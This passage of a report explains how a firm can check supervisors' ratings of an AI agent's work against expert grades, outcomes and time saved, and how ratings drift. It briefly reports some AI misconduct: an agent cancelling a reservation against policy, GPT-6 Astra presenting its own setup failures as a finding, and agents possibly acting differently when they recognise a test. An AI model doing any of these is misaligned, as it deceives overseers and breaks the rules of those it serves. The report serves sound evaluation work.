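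The third difference is that an agent can change overnight. The Taiwanese ratings accumulated over almost four years, during which the trainees improved gradually. An agent with a fixed version does not learn during a week of work unless its scaffold stores what it has done, so the firm can safely pool that week's scores. But when the vendor replaces the model, scores for the old version may no longer describe the new one. The firm may not be able to collect 600 scores from three busy people before the agent is replaced, but it can collect six scores from each of ten people in a day.

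The firm's estimates of how strict its supervisors are, and how much they differ over particular kinds of claim, should remain useful after each update as long as the staff and the form stay the same, because they describe the supervisors. The components that involve the agent need new data. A small pilot is usually enough for planning. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* found that, in one application with AI judges, a pilot led to the same recommendations about where to spend effort as a study eight times larger. If the firm grants permission in stages, it can also begin with a study just precise enough for the first stage and add scores before the next.

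## Checking ratings against expert grades and real outcomes

More supervisors and more claims make an agent's average score steadier, but they can't reveal an error that every supervisor misses. To learn how often supervisors give a 5 to a letter the insurer should never have sent, the firm needs a criterion, which is a better measure of the work to check the ratings against. It could ask an expert to grade the work again, wait for a later event such as a reversed claim or a reverted code change, or measure how much time the agent saves. Each of these measures has its own flaws, so a mismatch with the ratings doesn't always mean the supervisors were wrong.

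### Expert grades

The most direct way to check a supervisor's rating is to have someone who knows the work grade it too. A claims assessor reads the full file and decides whether the letter and the payment are right. The assessor can grade any draft, including those that were never sent, and the firm gets the results within days. The assessor should grade before seeing the supervisor's score so that the two grades are independent.

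The main drawback of expert grading is the time it takes, because a quick look can miss serious problems. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a researcher gave AI agents some of his own tasks. Claude Code rebuilt the website for a complex economic model. The site worked, but many of its predictions differed vastly from those of the official version. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article that looked acceptable, but after two rounds of feedback with about forty comments, it still contained so many small errors that the researcher preferred to start again. Newer models have replaced both, but an expert who spent only a minute on either result could easily have passed it.

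The result also depends on the expert's standard. Fortune (2026) reports an MIT study in which the AI models of late 2025 reached a score of 7 on roughly 65% of tasks, while their chance of reaching a 9, for "superior" work, never exceeded 50%. If an insurer asks its assessor whether the work is good without defining "good", the assessor could answer yes or no.

In an October 2026 test, Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, held six models to the standard it applies to its own employees. It gave them 11 tasks from its daily work, such as designing graphics and planning research (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received about as much context as a new employee would, had its own workspace and Google account, and attempted each task once, without help. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham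 and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

Hong and colleagues still count a 65% score as a failed task, because Epoch would have rejected or revised all of those outputs if a person had submitted them. The share of requirements an agent meets can differ greatly from the share of its work that is usable. Suppose an assessor checks ten requirements in each of the insurer's letters. (All figures about the insurer in this section are invented.) An agent that misses one requirement in every letter scores 90%, but none of its letters can be sent. An agent that misses all ten requirements in one letter out of ten also scores 90%, and nine out of ten of its letters can be sent.

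Some of the faults would have been hard for a non-expert to notice. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the tested models' output so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A supervisor who had never run such an experiment might have rated this as an interesting discovery. By the same standard, some work was good enough for Epoch to hand over. Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, so the researchers dropped that task from the test, and Epoch now partly automates it.

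Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's general index of benchmark results. Such a gap can be missed in a general index because the index averages over different skills. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives an example from the previous pair of models. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 on the overall index, 166 to 164, but trailed it on software engineering, 164 to 167.

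The 17-point gap was measured on Epoch's work and may not apply to an insurer's. It could also partly reflect luck, because the October test had only 11 tasks, with one attempt at each. Still, the gap is a good reason for a firm to have its own experts grade agents' work on its own tasks before choosing between two agents that look equal on a leaderboard.

An expert can also compare the agent's work with a finished example instead of a list of requirements. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a test in which human evaluators compared each AI deliverable with a paid professional's work on the same project. Claude Fable 5, an earlier version of the model in Epoch's tests, did at least as well as the professional on 15.8% of projects, roughly double the figure for Opus 4.8. With this method, evaluators don't have to decide what a score of 7 means.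 But someone must first pay a professional to do every project, and the professional's work may also contain mistakes.

### Later events and records

Data on later events cost less to collect than expert grades. The insurer can count the claims decisions it reverses, and a software firm can count the code changes its engineers undo. These events also show whether the work held up in use, which no grade of a draft can show.

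The main weakness of real outcomes as a check is that many errors never lead to a recorded event, such as a reversed decision. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 payments and gets 100 of them wrong, 60 too high and 40 too low. Customers dispute half of the low payments and none of the high ones, so the firm reverses 20 decisions and the agent's error rate appears to be 2% instead of 10%. A second agent that made 100 overpayments and no other errors would appear to be perfect. Firms can also reverse decisions that weren't errors, for example when they pay a valued customer out of goodwill or when engineers remove working code because plans have changed.

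Real outcomes also tend to arrive late. A customer may take months to dispute a refusal, and by then the firm may be using another version of the agent. Drafts that a supervisor rejects never reach a customer, so outcomes can show which drafts were wrongly approved but not which were wrongly rejected.

The firm can avoid the wait by checking its records for what the agent did. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) used τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents deal with simulated airline and retail customers under a written policy. In one conversation, a customer asked the agent to cancel a reservation, which the policy did not allow. The agent cancelled it anyway, and the conversation ended politely. An AI judge that read the conversation passed it.

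Im collected 2,160 such conversations, and two people labelled 120 of them. They found 11 in which the agent had made a forbidden change to the records. The AI judge, a small model, passed all 11. A simple rule caught all 11 by checking whether the task called for any change to the database and whether the agent had made one. The insurer could similarly have an assessor list the claims that should receive no payment and compare the list with the ledger. That would reveal the payments for slow leaks even if every letter read well.

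Such a rule catches only one kind of error. The annotators found 53 conversations in which the agent handled the records wrongly, and the rule caught 24 of them. In 25 of the 29 it missed, the agent was right to change something but made the wrong change or made it at the wrong time. The insurer's comparison would similarly miss a £900 payment on a claim worth £400.

Im's results suggest checking an AI judge before using it in place of an expert. The small judge gave the same verdict on a second reading of a conversation 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring on only 56.2% of conversations. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 6 of the 11 forbidden changes. With the policy document in its instructions, it caught all 11, but it also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the annotators considered fully correct.

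No study published in 2026 seems to have compared supervisors' ratings of a deployed agent with what later happened to the same work. The closest evidence comes from research comparing task times with people's impressions of how much AI helps them.

### Time saved

Directors like time as a criterion because it is easy to convert into money. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known test of this criterion, a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to cut the time per task by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

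The tools dated from the first half of 2025 and are far weaker than present ones, so the slowdown no longer applies. The result is still instructive because the developers' overall impression contradicted the times they themselves reported for each task. A manager who sincerely says that the claims agent saves an hour a day may be just as wrong.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The table shows the change in task time when AI was allowed, as METR (2026) reported it in February.

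| Developers | Change in time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, later trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, later trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because the comparison had become hard to run. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI, so the tasks on which AI helps most were often missing. Developers who ran agents in the background while doing something else also found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

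An insurer would face the same problems. Once staff depend on the agent, few will volunteer to draft letters without it, and a manager who approves drafts between phone calls cannot easily record the minutes spent on each. Time saved also doesn't measure quality, since a manager who approves a wrong payment after ten seconds saves more time than one who finds the mistake.

Later impressions are more enthusiastic, but few people have checked them. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast. Median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. The researchers could inspect public work by two of the seven and concluded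 that both had overstated the gain.

METR recommends that future surveys ask managers or productivity researchers, who might give more grounded answers. This is plausible, but the survey did not test it. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been. If so, showing supervisors their past mistakes could make their ratings more accurate and give the firm a way to correct them.

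### How random error hides a real connection

Suppose the insurer's assessor regrades 100 drafts on the same five-point scale, and the correlation between the assessor's grades and the supervisors' scores is 0.48. That looks poor, but both sets of scores contain random error, which pulls a correlation towards zero:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of ratings × reliability of criterion).

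If the supervisors' scores have a reliability of 0.50 and the assessor's grades 0.72, the two would correlate at only 0.60 (the square root of 0.50 × 0.72) even if the supervisors valued exactly the same things as the assessor. Dividing the observed correlation of 0.48 by 0.60 gives an estimated true correlation of 0.80, so the supervisors seem to be judging much the same qualities as the assessor, but inconsistently. Ratings of employees have a reliability of about 0.6, so they could not correlate above 0.77 even with a perfect measure of performance.

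The 0.80 applies to ratings without random error, but the firm has to make decisions with ratings that contain such error. To see how useful its ratings are, the firm should correct only for the error in the assessor's grades, which gives 0.48 / √0.72, or 0.57. It can also reduce the error in the ratings by averaging three supervisors' scores. The average would have a reliability of 0.75, and the observed correlation should rise from 0.48 to about 0.59.

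The correction is easy to abuse because assuming a lower reliability gives a higher corrected correlation. Assuming a reliability of 0.30 for the ratings, for example, would give 1.03, which is impossible. Uncertainty in the observed correlation also carries over to the corrected one. With 100 drafts, a correlation of 0.48 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.31 to 0.62, so the corrected value could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.

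The formula also assumes that the two sets of errors are unrelated. If the assessor trained the supervisors and they all misread the same clause, the shared mistake raises the observed correlation, and the correction raises it further. A correlation, corrected or not, also doesn't show whether the scores are too high. A firm that wants to know how much of the agent's work is acceptable has to compare the supervisors' verdicts with the assessor's.

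### Combining many ratings with a few expert grades

The insurer has thousands of cheap but biased verdicts from supervisors and can afford perhaps a hundred from expert assessors. Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method for combining the two. It was designed for machine predictions but works equally well with lay ratings. The analyst averages the supervisors' verdicts, then corrects the result by the average error found in the sample that assessors have checked.

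Suppose supervisors pass 86% of 2,000 drafts. The firm picks 100 of the drafts at random, and assessors grade them without seeing the supervisors' verdicts.

| | Assessor passes | Assessor fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor passes | 78 | 9 | 87 |
| Supervisor fails | 2 | 11 | 13 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The assessors overturn nine passes and two fails, so the supervisors' pass rate in the sample is 7 points too high. The estimate for all 2,000 drafts is

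86% + (80% − 87%) = 79%.

The standard error has two parts. One comes from the supervisors' pass rate, which is very precise because it rests on 2,000 verdicts. The other comes from the correction, which is −1 for nine of the regraded drafts, +1 for two and 0 for the other 89. Its variance is 0.11 − 0.07², or about 0.105. The standard error is therefore

√(0.86 × 0.14 / 2,000 + 0.105 / 100) = 0.033,

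or 3.3 percentage points. The assessors' grades alone would give an estimate of 80% with a standard error of √(0.80 × 0.20 / 100), or 4.0 points. To reach 3.3 points without the ratings, the firm would need about 144 expert grades instead of 100.

The ratings alone measure only how often supervisors pass drafts. Their 95% confidence interval, 84.5% to 87.5%, is much narrower than that of either estimate, and it barely overlaps the combined estimate's interval of 72.5% to 85.5%. Another 10,000 ratings would hardly reduce the combined estimate's standard error, which would still be about 3.3 points. To reduce it to 2 points, the firm would need about 310 expert grades.

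Unlike the correction for false passes, this method needs no separate estimates of how often supervisors pass good and bad work. It saves effort only if supervisors and assessors usually agree. In this example, if the assessors overturned more than about 16 verdicts in 100, the combined estimate would be less precise than the expert grades alone. A refined version avoids this by giving the supervisors' verdicts less weight when they are less accurate. The best weight here would be about 0.7, which would lower the standard error slightly, to 3.2 points.

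The method depends on choosing the regraded drafts at random, because the firm applies the error rates found in those drafts to all the others. In many offices, experts see only the work that a supervisor has rejected. If this firm had done the same, its assessors would have overturned about 15% of the fails but never seen a false pass. The firm would then have raised its estimate of the pass rate from 86% to about 88%, when it should have lowered it to 79%. If supervisors send the assessors the drafts they found difficult, the sample will probably contain too many errors, and the agent will look worse than it is.

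The firm may choose more drafts of one kind than another, provided that it picks them at random within each kind and weights the results. Im chose the 120 conversations in this way, partly according to how the automatic evaluators had disagreed about them, and weighted them to represent all 2,160. Suppose the insurer regrades 50 of the 1,720 passed drafts and 50 of the 280 failed ones, and the assessors overturn five passes and eight fails. They have then passed 45 drafts from the first group and eight from the second, or 53% of those regraded. But each draft from the first group represents 34.4 drafts and each from the second only 5.6, so the weighted estimate of the pass rate for all 2,000 is about 80%.

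Differences in strictness between supervisors largely cancel out of the combined estimate, because a strict supervisor lowers both the 86% and the 87%. The assessor's strictness still affects the estimate, and if one assessor grades all 100 drafts, the standard error of 3.3 points does not account for the possibility that another assessor would have passed fewer of them.

### When the experts disagree

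That possibility is serious because even people reading the same policy document can disagree about whether an agent followed it. Im and a second annotator, a product manager at the same organisation, labelled the 120 conversations independently. Neither could see the automatic evaluators' verdicts or the benchmark's stored answers.

| Question | Same answer | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent handle the request correctly? | 84% | 0.69 |
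| Was it right to change the records, or to leave them alone? | 75% | 0.48 |
| Did it comply with the policy? | 74% | 0.31 |

The last row shows the agreement after an attempt to improve it. The annotators had at first agreed about compliance on only 65% of the conversations. They met and settled on a narrower rule, under which an agent complied if the final state of the records was allowed, even if the agent had made and corrected missteps. When they independently answered the compliance question again, agreement rose to 74%, but kappa stayed low because both annotators now answered "compliant" more often.

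Disagreement between experts limits how well any supervisor can appear to do. The two annotators disagreed about compliance on 31 of the 120 conversations, and on each of those a third person could agree with only one of them, so nobody's average agreement with the two could exceed 87%. If a supervisor agrees with the insurer's assessors 80% of the time, the firm should compare that figure with how often the assessors agree with one another before sending the supervisor for training.

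The annotators met again to settle their remaining differences, which affected 62 of the 120 conversations, and recorded a reason for each decision. Im also kept the original labels and repeated the analysis using only the answers that both annotators had given independently. The main conclusions about handling requests and changing records still held. The ranking of the evaluators on compliance changed, so Im draws no conclusion about which one judges it best. An insurer can run the same check on its own assessors' grades, but the undisputed drafts alone are a poor measure of the supervisors' accuracy because they are likely to be the easy ones.

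A firm can also reduce the disagreement by asking narrower questions. Im proposes turning each clause of a policy into a check on particular events in the agent's log. "Did the agent follow the policy?" would become "Was the cover in force on the date of the damage?" and "Is the payment below the limit?" Assessors should rarely disagree on those. They may still disagree on whether a leak that lasted nine days was "gradual", which more grading will not settle. The head of claims can decide how the firm reads the word, and assessors can then grade against that decision.

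If no one has the authority to decide, the insurer can calculate the result separately for each expert. Suppose the first assessor passes 80 of the 100 drafts and a second assessor passes 74 of the same drafts. The combined estimate is 79% by the first assessor's standard and 73% by the second's. If the directors require 90%, both estimates are too low, so the disagreement doesn't matter. If they require 75%, only the first estimate is high enough, so the directors have to choose between the assessors' standards before they can say whether the agent meets the requirement.

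## What happens to the ratings when deployment changes

Suppose the insurer's supervisors pass 87% of the claims agent's drafts in spring and 75% in autumn. (All figures about the insurer in this section are invented.) The agent may have become worse, but the pass rate could also fall with no change in the agent if the autumn claims were harder, the supervisors had become stricter, or a new form made errors easier to see. A distribution shift is any difference between the conditions in which a firm collects its scores and those in which the agent works. The difference can be in the tasks, the agent, the raters or the scoring conditions, and the remedy depends on which of them changed.

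Several aspects of a deployment often change at once. Between March and August 2026, the firm behind the job-interview agent that Zhang and Esposito studied updated the agent three times and added a stricter reviewer. Over the same period, the share of interviews that were for software jobs rose from 17% to 27%, and the share of applicants who came through referrals fell from 79% to 44%.

### When the mix of tasks changes

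Assume for now that every score is correct. The agent handles 95% of routine claims correctly and 55% of hard ones. When 20% of claims are hard, its success rate is

0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.55 = 0.87.

After a stormy autumn, half the claims are hard, and the rate is

0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.55 = 0.75.

If the firm recorded the type of each claim, it could have predicted the 75% from its spring scores. Say it has 200 of them, with 152 passes on 160 routine claims and 22 passes on 40 hard ones. Reweighting gives each score a weight equal to the type's present share of claims divided by its share when the firm collected the scores. A routine claim gets 0.50/0.80, or 0.625, and a hard one gets 0.50/0.20, or 2.5. The reweighted pass rate is

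(152 × 0.625 + 22 × 2.5) / 200 = 0.75.

The estimate is less precise than it looks, because 40 hard claims now supply half of it. Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares:

200² / (160 × 0.625² + 40 × 2.5²) = 40,000 / 312.5 = 128.

The 200 ratings therefore carry about as much information as 128 ratings of claims drawn from the autumn mix. This rule of thumb is based only on the weights. The actual loss is slightly greater because results vary more on hard claims than on routine ones. The standard error is 4.0 percentage points, compared with 3.1 for 200 new ratings. A larger shift in the mix would lose much more information. If only 5% of the spring claims had been hard, the 200 ratings would carry about as much information as 38 ratings from the autumn mix.

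Reweighting cannot supply evidence about a kind of task that nobody scored. If the insurer starts to cover holiday homes, it cannot calculate a weight for those claims, because that would mean dividing by their share in spring, which was zero. The insurer can only set limits on the agent's overall success rate. If holiday homes make up 10% of the new claims and the agent succeeds on 75% of the rest, that rate could be anywhere from 67.5% to 77.5%.

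The method also assumes that hard claims in autumn resemble hard claims in spring. If "hard" meant a disputed bill in spring and a collapsed roof in autumn, the 55% no longer applies, and staff could not detect the problem from the weights. Staff must also be able to classify a claim before they know how the agent handled it, because the calculation is circular if they call a claim hard when the agent got it wrong.

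### How far a limited set of tests can reach

In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Wu, Sima and Szpankowski ask when results on some tasks can support a claim about others. They define a capability as a summary of how a model performs across a whole family of tasks, including those the evaluator doesn't test. An environment is a particular mix of tasks, such as the claims that reach one branch of the insurer.

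If environments have nothing in common, results from one don't help with the next, so ten environments need roughly ten times as many tests as one. If they overlap, the same tests can serve all of them, and the number of tests needed depends mainly on how different the environments are and only slightly on how many there are.

In symbols, let *f* be the agent, *z* a task and ℓ(*z*) the loss on that task, such as 1 for an error and 0 for a success. The agent's error rate in environment *p* is the average loss over tasks drawn from *p*:

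μₚ(*f*) = E[ℓ(*z*)], with *z* drawn from *p*.

The evaluator draws the test tasks from a single mix *q* and reweights the results for each environment. The chi-squared divergence measures how far *p* is from *q*:

χ²(*p*‖*q*) = Σ (*p*(*z*) − *q*(*z*))² / *q*(*z*), summed over the kinds of task.

For the insurer, *p* is the autumn mix (half routine, half hard) and *q* is the spring mix (80% routine, 20% hard), so the divergence is 0.3²/0.8 + 0.3²/0.2, or 0.5625. Dividing 200 by 1 + 0.5625 gives 128, the same effective sample size as before. If *p* includes a kind of task that *q* lacks, the divergence is infinite.

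The insurer does not have to test on the spring mix, however. The chi-squared radius *V* is the largest divergence the evaluator has to accept after choosing the best possible *q*:

*V* = minimum over *q* of the maximum over *p* of χ²(*p*‖*q*).

If the insurer expects both the spring and the autumn mix, the best choice is to make 35% of the test claims hard. The divergence from each mix is then about 0.099, so 200 ratings are worth 182 for either season. With the spring mix as the test mix, they would be worth 200 for spring and 128 for autumn. The 35% test set would work equally well for twenty branches whose shares of hard claims all lay between 20% and 50%, because none of their mixes would be further from the test mix than the two seasonal ones.

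Wu and colleagues prove that the number of tests needed is at most of the order of

(1 + *V*) × log(*m*/δ) / ε²,

where *m* is the number of environments, ε is the error that the evaluator will tolerate in each estimated rate, and δ is the accepted chance of exceeding it. The formula shows how the cost grows but does not give an exact number of tests. They also prove that, for tests drawn from a fixed mix, the growth with *V* is unavoidable as long as no environment relies heavily on tasks that the tests almost never include.

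The outlook is much worse for abilities that work like rules, such as never paying on a lapsed policy. A rule must hold in every possible case, and an agent could make all its errors in a small region that no test reaches. Suppose 30 yes-or-no facts describe an insurance claim, which allows about a billion combinations, and that in a numbered list of these combinations the agent fails on 1,001 in a row, starting at a random point. An evaluator who runs 268,000 tests has at most about a one-in-four chance of hitting any of the failures. If the tests miss them all, the results are identical to those of a perfect agent.

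Wu and colleagues prove a general version of this result. It holds even if the evaluator knows that the agent's behaviour follows fairly simple logic, because a short rule can describe a block of consecutive failures. Testing can succeed if the evaluator knows more about how errors would be spread across inputs. Their example is parity functions, which compute whether the number of ones among certain inputs is odd. A wrong parity function disagrees with the right one on exactly half of all inputs, so a few random tests will expose it.

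The result means that no number of good scores can prove that the agent will never make a particular payment. It does not undermine a claim such as "fewer than 3 errors in 100", because 1,001 failures in a billion equally common cases would hardly affect that rate.

### When tasks become longer

An insurer might test its agent on single letters and then let it manage whole claims, from the first call to the final payment. If each step succeeds independently with probability *r*, a task of *H* steps succeeds with probability *r*<sup>*H*</sup>. An agent that gets 98% of steps right would complete 82% of ten-step tasks but only 36% of fifty-step tasks.

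*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine models and found that this formula fitted better than two alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Some models' success rates fell more suddenly. On a task that involved following a hidden chain one link at a time, Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time with two or four links, 87% of the time with eight and 13% with sixteen. Its perfect record on the short chains did not predict the drop on longer ones. Because the tasks are artificial and most of the models are small or old, the study illustrates how errors can accumulate but does not indicate when a present-day agent would fail.

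In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open-weight models on more realistic work, using 396 tasks grouped by how long a person would need. The average success rate fell from 76.3% on tasks of up to five minutes to 52.1% on tasks of two hours or more. When measured by average scores with partial credit, the decline varied greatly with the kind of work.

| Work | Up to 5 minutes | 5–30 minutes | 30–120 minutes | 2 hours or more |
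|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

This is probably because the time a task takes a person is a poor measure of how much an agent has to do. According to Khanal and colleagues, a document task that takes a person about 50 minutes may require only 4 to 8 tool calls, while a software task of the same length requires 15 to 25.

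Task length also changed the ranking. GLM-4.5 Air had the highest success rate on the shortest tasks, 94.9%, though three others were within about two points. On the longest tasks its rate fell to 66.7%, while theirs fell to around 80%. A firm choosing among the four based on short tasks would have had no reason to avoid GLM-4.5 Air.

Longer tasks are not always harder for agents. The Remote Labor Index compares agents' work with a paid professional's on real freelance projects such as product design and animation. The Center for AI Safety, which developed it with Scale Labs, found that agents' success did not fall as the time a professional had needed rose. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they cannot do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music. The insurer should therefore not assume that long claims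 are the hard ones, and can check by scoring a few claims of each length.

### When the agent changes

A firm knows when it updates its own agent, but the agent can also change without an entry in the log. Zhang and Esposito compared the interview agent's adjusted scores with the record of updates. The largest jump, 0.34 standard deviations, came around 1 June, seven weeks after the last recorded update to the agent in use. The data don't show whether someone changed a setting without logging it, the vendor altered the model without renaming it, or the interviews themselves changed.

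Zhang and Esposito also estimated how quickly scores go out of date. Uncertainty about the agent's present level grows with the time since the last batch:

variance after *h* weeks = variance at the last batch + *q* × *h*,

where *q* now stands for the variance that unexplained changes add each week. At their estimate of *q*, it would take about five weeks for the uncertainty to become as large as the change in scores around the firm's most consequential update. Fourteen batches give only a rough estimate, and the true figure could be anywhere from 1 to 21 weeks. The agent also moved in a few jumps, so the scores did not lose value at a steady rate. Another firm should not copy the five weeks, but it can make the same calculation from its own scores.

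Agents may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports that file paths had been revealing a benchmark's name to the agents taking it.

### When the scorer cannot keep up with the agent

An unchanged scorer can still become less accurate, because a new agent makes different mistakes. The Remote Labor Index provides the clearest measurement, although its scorer was an AI system. Human evaluation is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opens and compares the agent's work and the professional's. The developers calibrated it on four older agents, setting its threshold so that it accepted about 3% of their work, as the human evaluators had. They then applied it to two newer agents.

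| Agent | Accepted by people | Accepted by the judge | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four older agents | 3.3% | about 3% | none |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

The judge still ranked the agents almost exactly as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, and put the two newer ones in the right order. It would have been good enough for choosing between agents, but badly misleading about how much of their work a client would accept.

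One architecture project shows how an AI judge could go wrong. The client wanted a floor plan, furniture layouts and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator along with a crude, misshapen 3D model. An evaluator has to open the 3D model in the right software and inspect it to notice the problem, so an AI judge that cannot operate the software reliably will miss it.

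The human verdicts are also an imperfect standard. Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement among evaluators, with a majority of three deciding each project. Much of that agreement could arise by chance, because two people who each accepted 3% of projects at random would agree about 94% of the time.

It is unknown whether lay supervisors would overrate newer agents by as much, but they could do so for the same reason, since a manager who cannot open a 3D model would also have to judge it from the picture. The insurer estimated its correction for false passes from an older agent's mistakes, so the correction has the same weakness as the judge's threshold.

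### When supervisors become more lenient or stricter

Supervisors can also change how they judge. People who check mostly good work may gradually check less carefully, which psychologists call habituation. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for habituation in public software projects, where human reviewers decide whether to accept code written by AI agents. They took 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten such contributions in 2025, and compared the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half.

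Between the reviewers' first and last tenths of reviews, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and the average number of comments per review fell by 22%. The median time between a contribution and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which may reflect a growing backlog, although the data do not show how long anyone spent reading. The researchers think the most likely explanation is that reviewers became habituated as their workload grew.

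The agents may simply have improved, and the researchers acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality. Some of their other evidence fits that explanation equally well. Reviewers made fewer comments, but better code needs fewer comments. In the same projects, approvals of code written by people fell, which is evidence against a general rise in leniency but could also happen if only the agents' code was improving. Stronger support for habituation comes from a calculation in which a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did. But every reviewer gains experience over time, so the two effects are hard to separate.

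*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up on the same data, confirmed the rise in approvals and found that it was gradual. Reviewers commented less often, but the study found no decline in how varied, technically specific or constructive their comments were. A manager who reads supervisors' comments for signs of fading attention could therefore miss it.

Raters can also become stricter over time. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for one, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The votes ran from May 2023 to August 2024 and covered pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that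 people judged often in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

The rise remained when Chen and colleagues controlled for the language, subject and difficulty of the questions, and when they compared votes from the same internet address. People who joined later were also stricter on their first vote, probably because they had already used better models elsewhere. Yet in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner did not change, so people still preferred the same answers even as they became less willing to call any of them acceptable.

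We can therefore neither assume that supervisors will become more lenient nor apply a standard correction for leniency. Circumstances may explain the difference. Visitors to the Arena could reject both answers without consequence and kept meeting better models, while a code reviewer who rejects a contribution creates more work. The insurer's supervisors have a workload similar to the code reviewers', but they may also use better AI at home. Either way, the threshold an agent must reach is more likely to drift than the ranking of two agents that supervisors judge in the same month.

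### When the scoring conditions change

Changing the form, the deadline or the information on the screen can change scores even if the supervisors' standards do not move. Suppose, as before, that supervisors pass 95% of good drafts and 50% of bad ones, so an agent that succeeds on 80% of claims appears to succeed on 86%. The firm then starts to display the relevant policy clause beside each letter, and supervisors now pass only 30% of bad drafts. The observed rate becomes

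0.95 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.82.

The check has improved, but on a chart it looks as though the agent has become worse.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of AI systems that mark essays, found that changing the scoring method, with the same essays in the same language, shifted the judges' severity by between −0.79 and +0.41 standard deviations. Because the judges did not all shift in the same direction, no single adjustment would have corrected them. A firm that has to change its rating form should have every supervisor score one batch of work on both versions before it drops the old one.

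### Finding out what changed

Some warning signs take no extra work to collect. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests watching whether review time falls while approvals stay the same, whether supervisors spend no longer on complicated work than on simple work, and whether they disagree with the agent less and less. None of these proves that supervisors are careless, since experienced people also work faster and a better agent gives them less to dispute, but each is a reason to run one of the checks below.

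The simplest way to check whether supervisors' standards have changed is to have them unknowingly rate some old work again. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical device in research papers, hid 80 repeated items among those that each of two annotators labelled. The annotators gave the same label again to 61 and 67 of them. The direction of the changes matters more than their number. One annotator changed three items to "annoying" and four from it, which looks like ordinary inconsistency. The other changed two to "annoying" and none from it. This annotator's rate of "annoying" labels for one group of papers also rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between batches labelled on different days. Eighty repeats were too few to determine whether that annotator's standard had changed.

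Repeats are more informative when the firm knows which of the old drafts were good. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes this method for AI judges. The evaluator keeps a fixed set of anchor cases with human grades, and the current judge rescores them at regular intervals. A change in the system under evaluation cannot affect old cases, so if the judge's scores on them move, the judge must have changed. The method attributed the change correctly in all 60 trials in which a newer version replaced the judge, and in 110 of the 120 in which the judge received stricter instructions.

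For the insurer, the anchors could be 60 closed drafts that an assessor has graded, 40 of them good and 20 bad. In March, supervisors pass 38 of the good drafts and 10 of the bad ones. In September they pass 38 and 15. The share of bad work that they pass has risen from 50% to 75%, so an agent that still succeeds on 80% of claims would now appear to succeed on 91% instead of 86%. With the new rates, the correction for false passes gives the right answer again:

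(0.91 − 0.75) / (0.95 − 0.75) = 0.80.

Twenty bad drafts is a small sample, however. If five verdicts changed from fail to pass and none changed from pass to fail, chance alone would produce a result this one-sided, in either direction, about once in 16 times.

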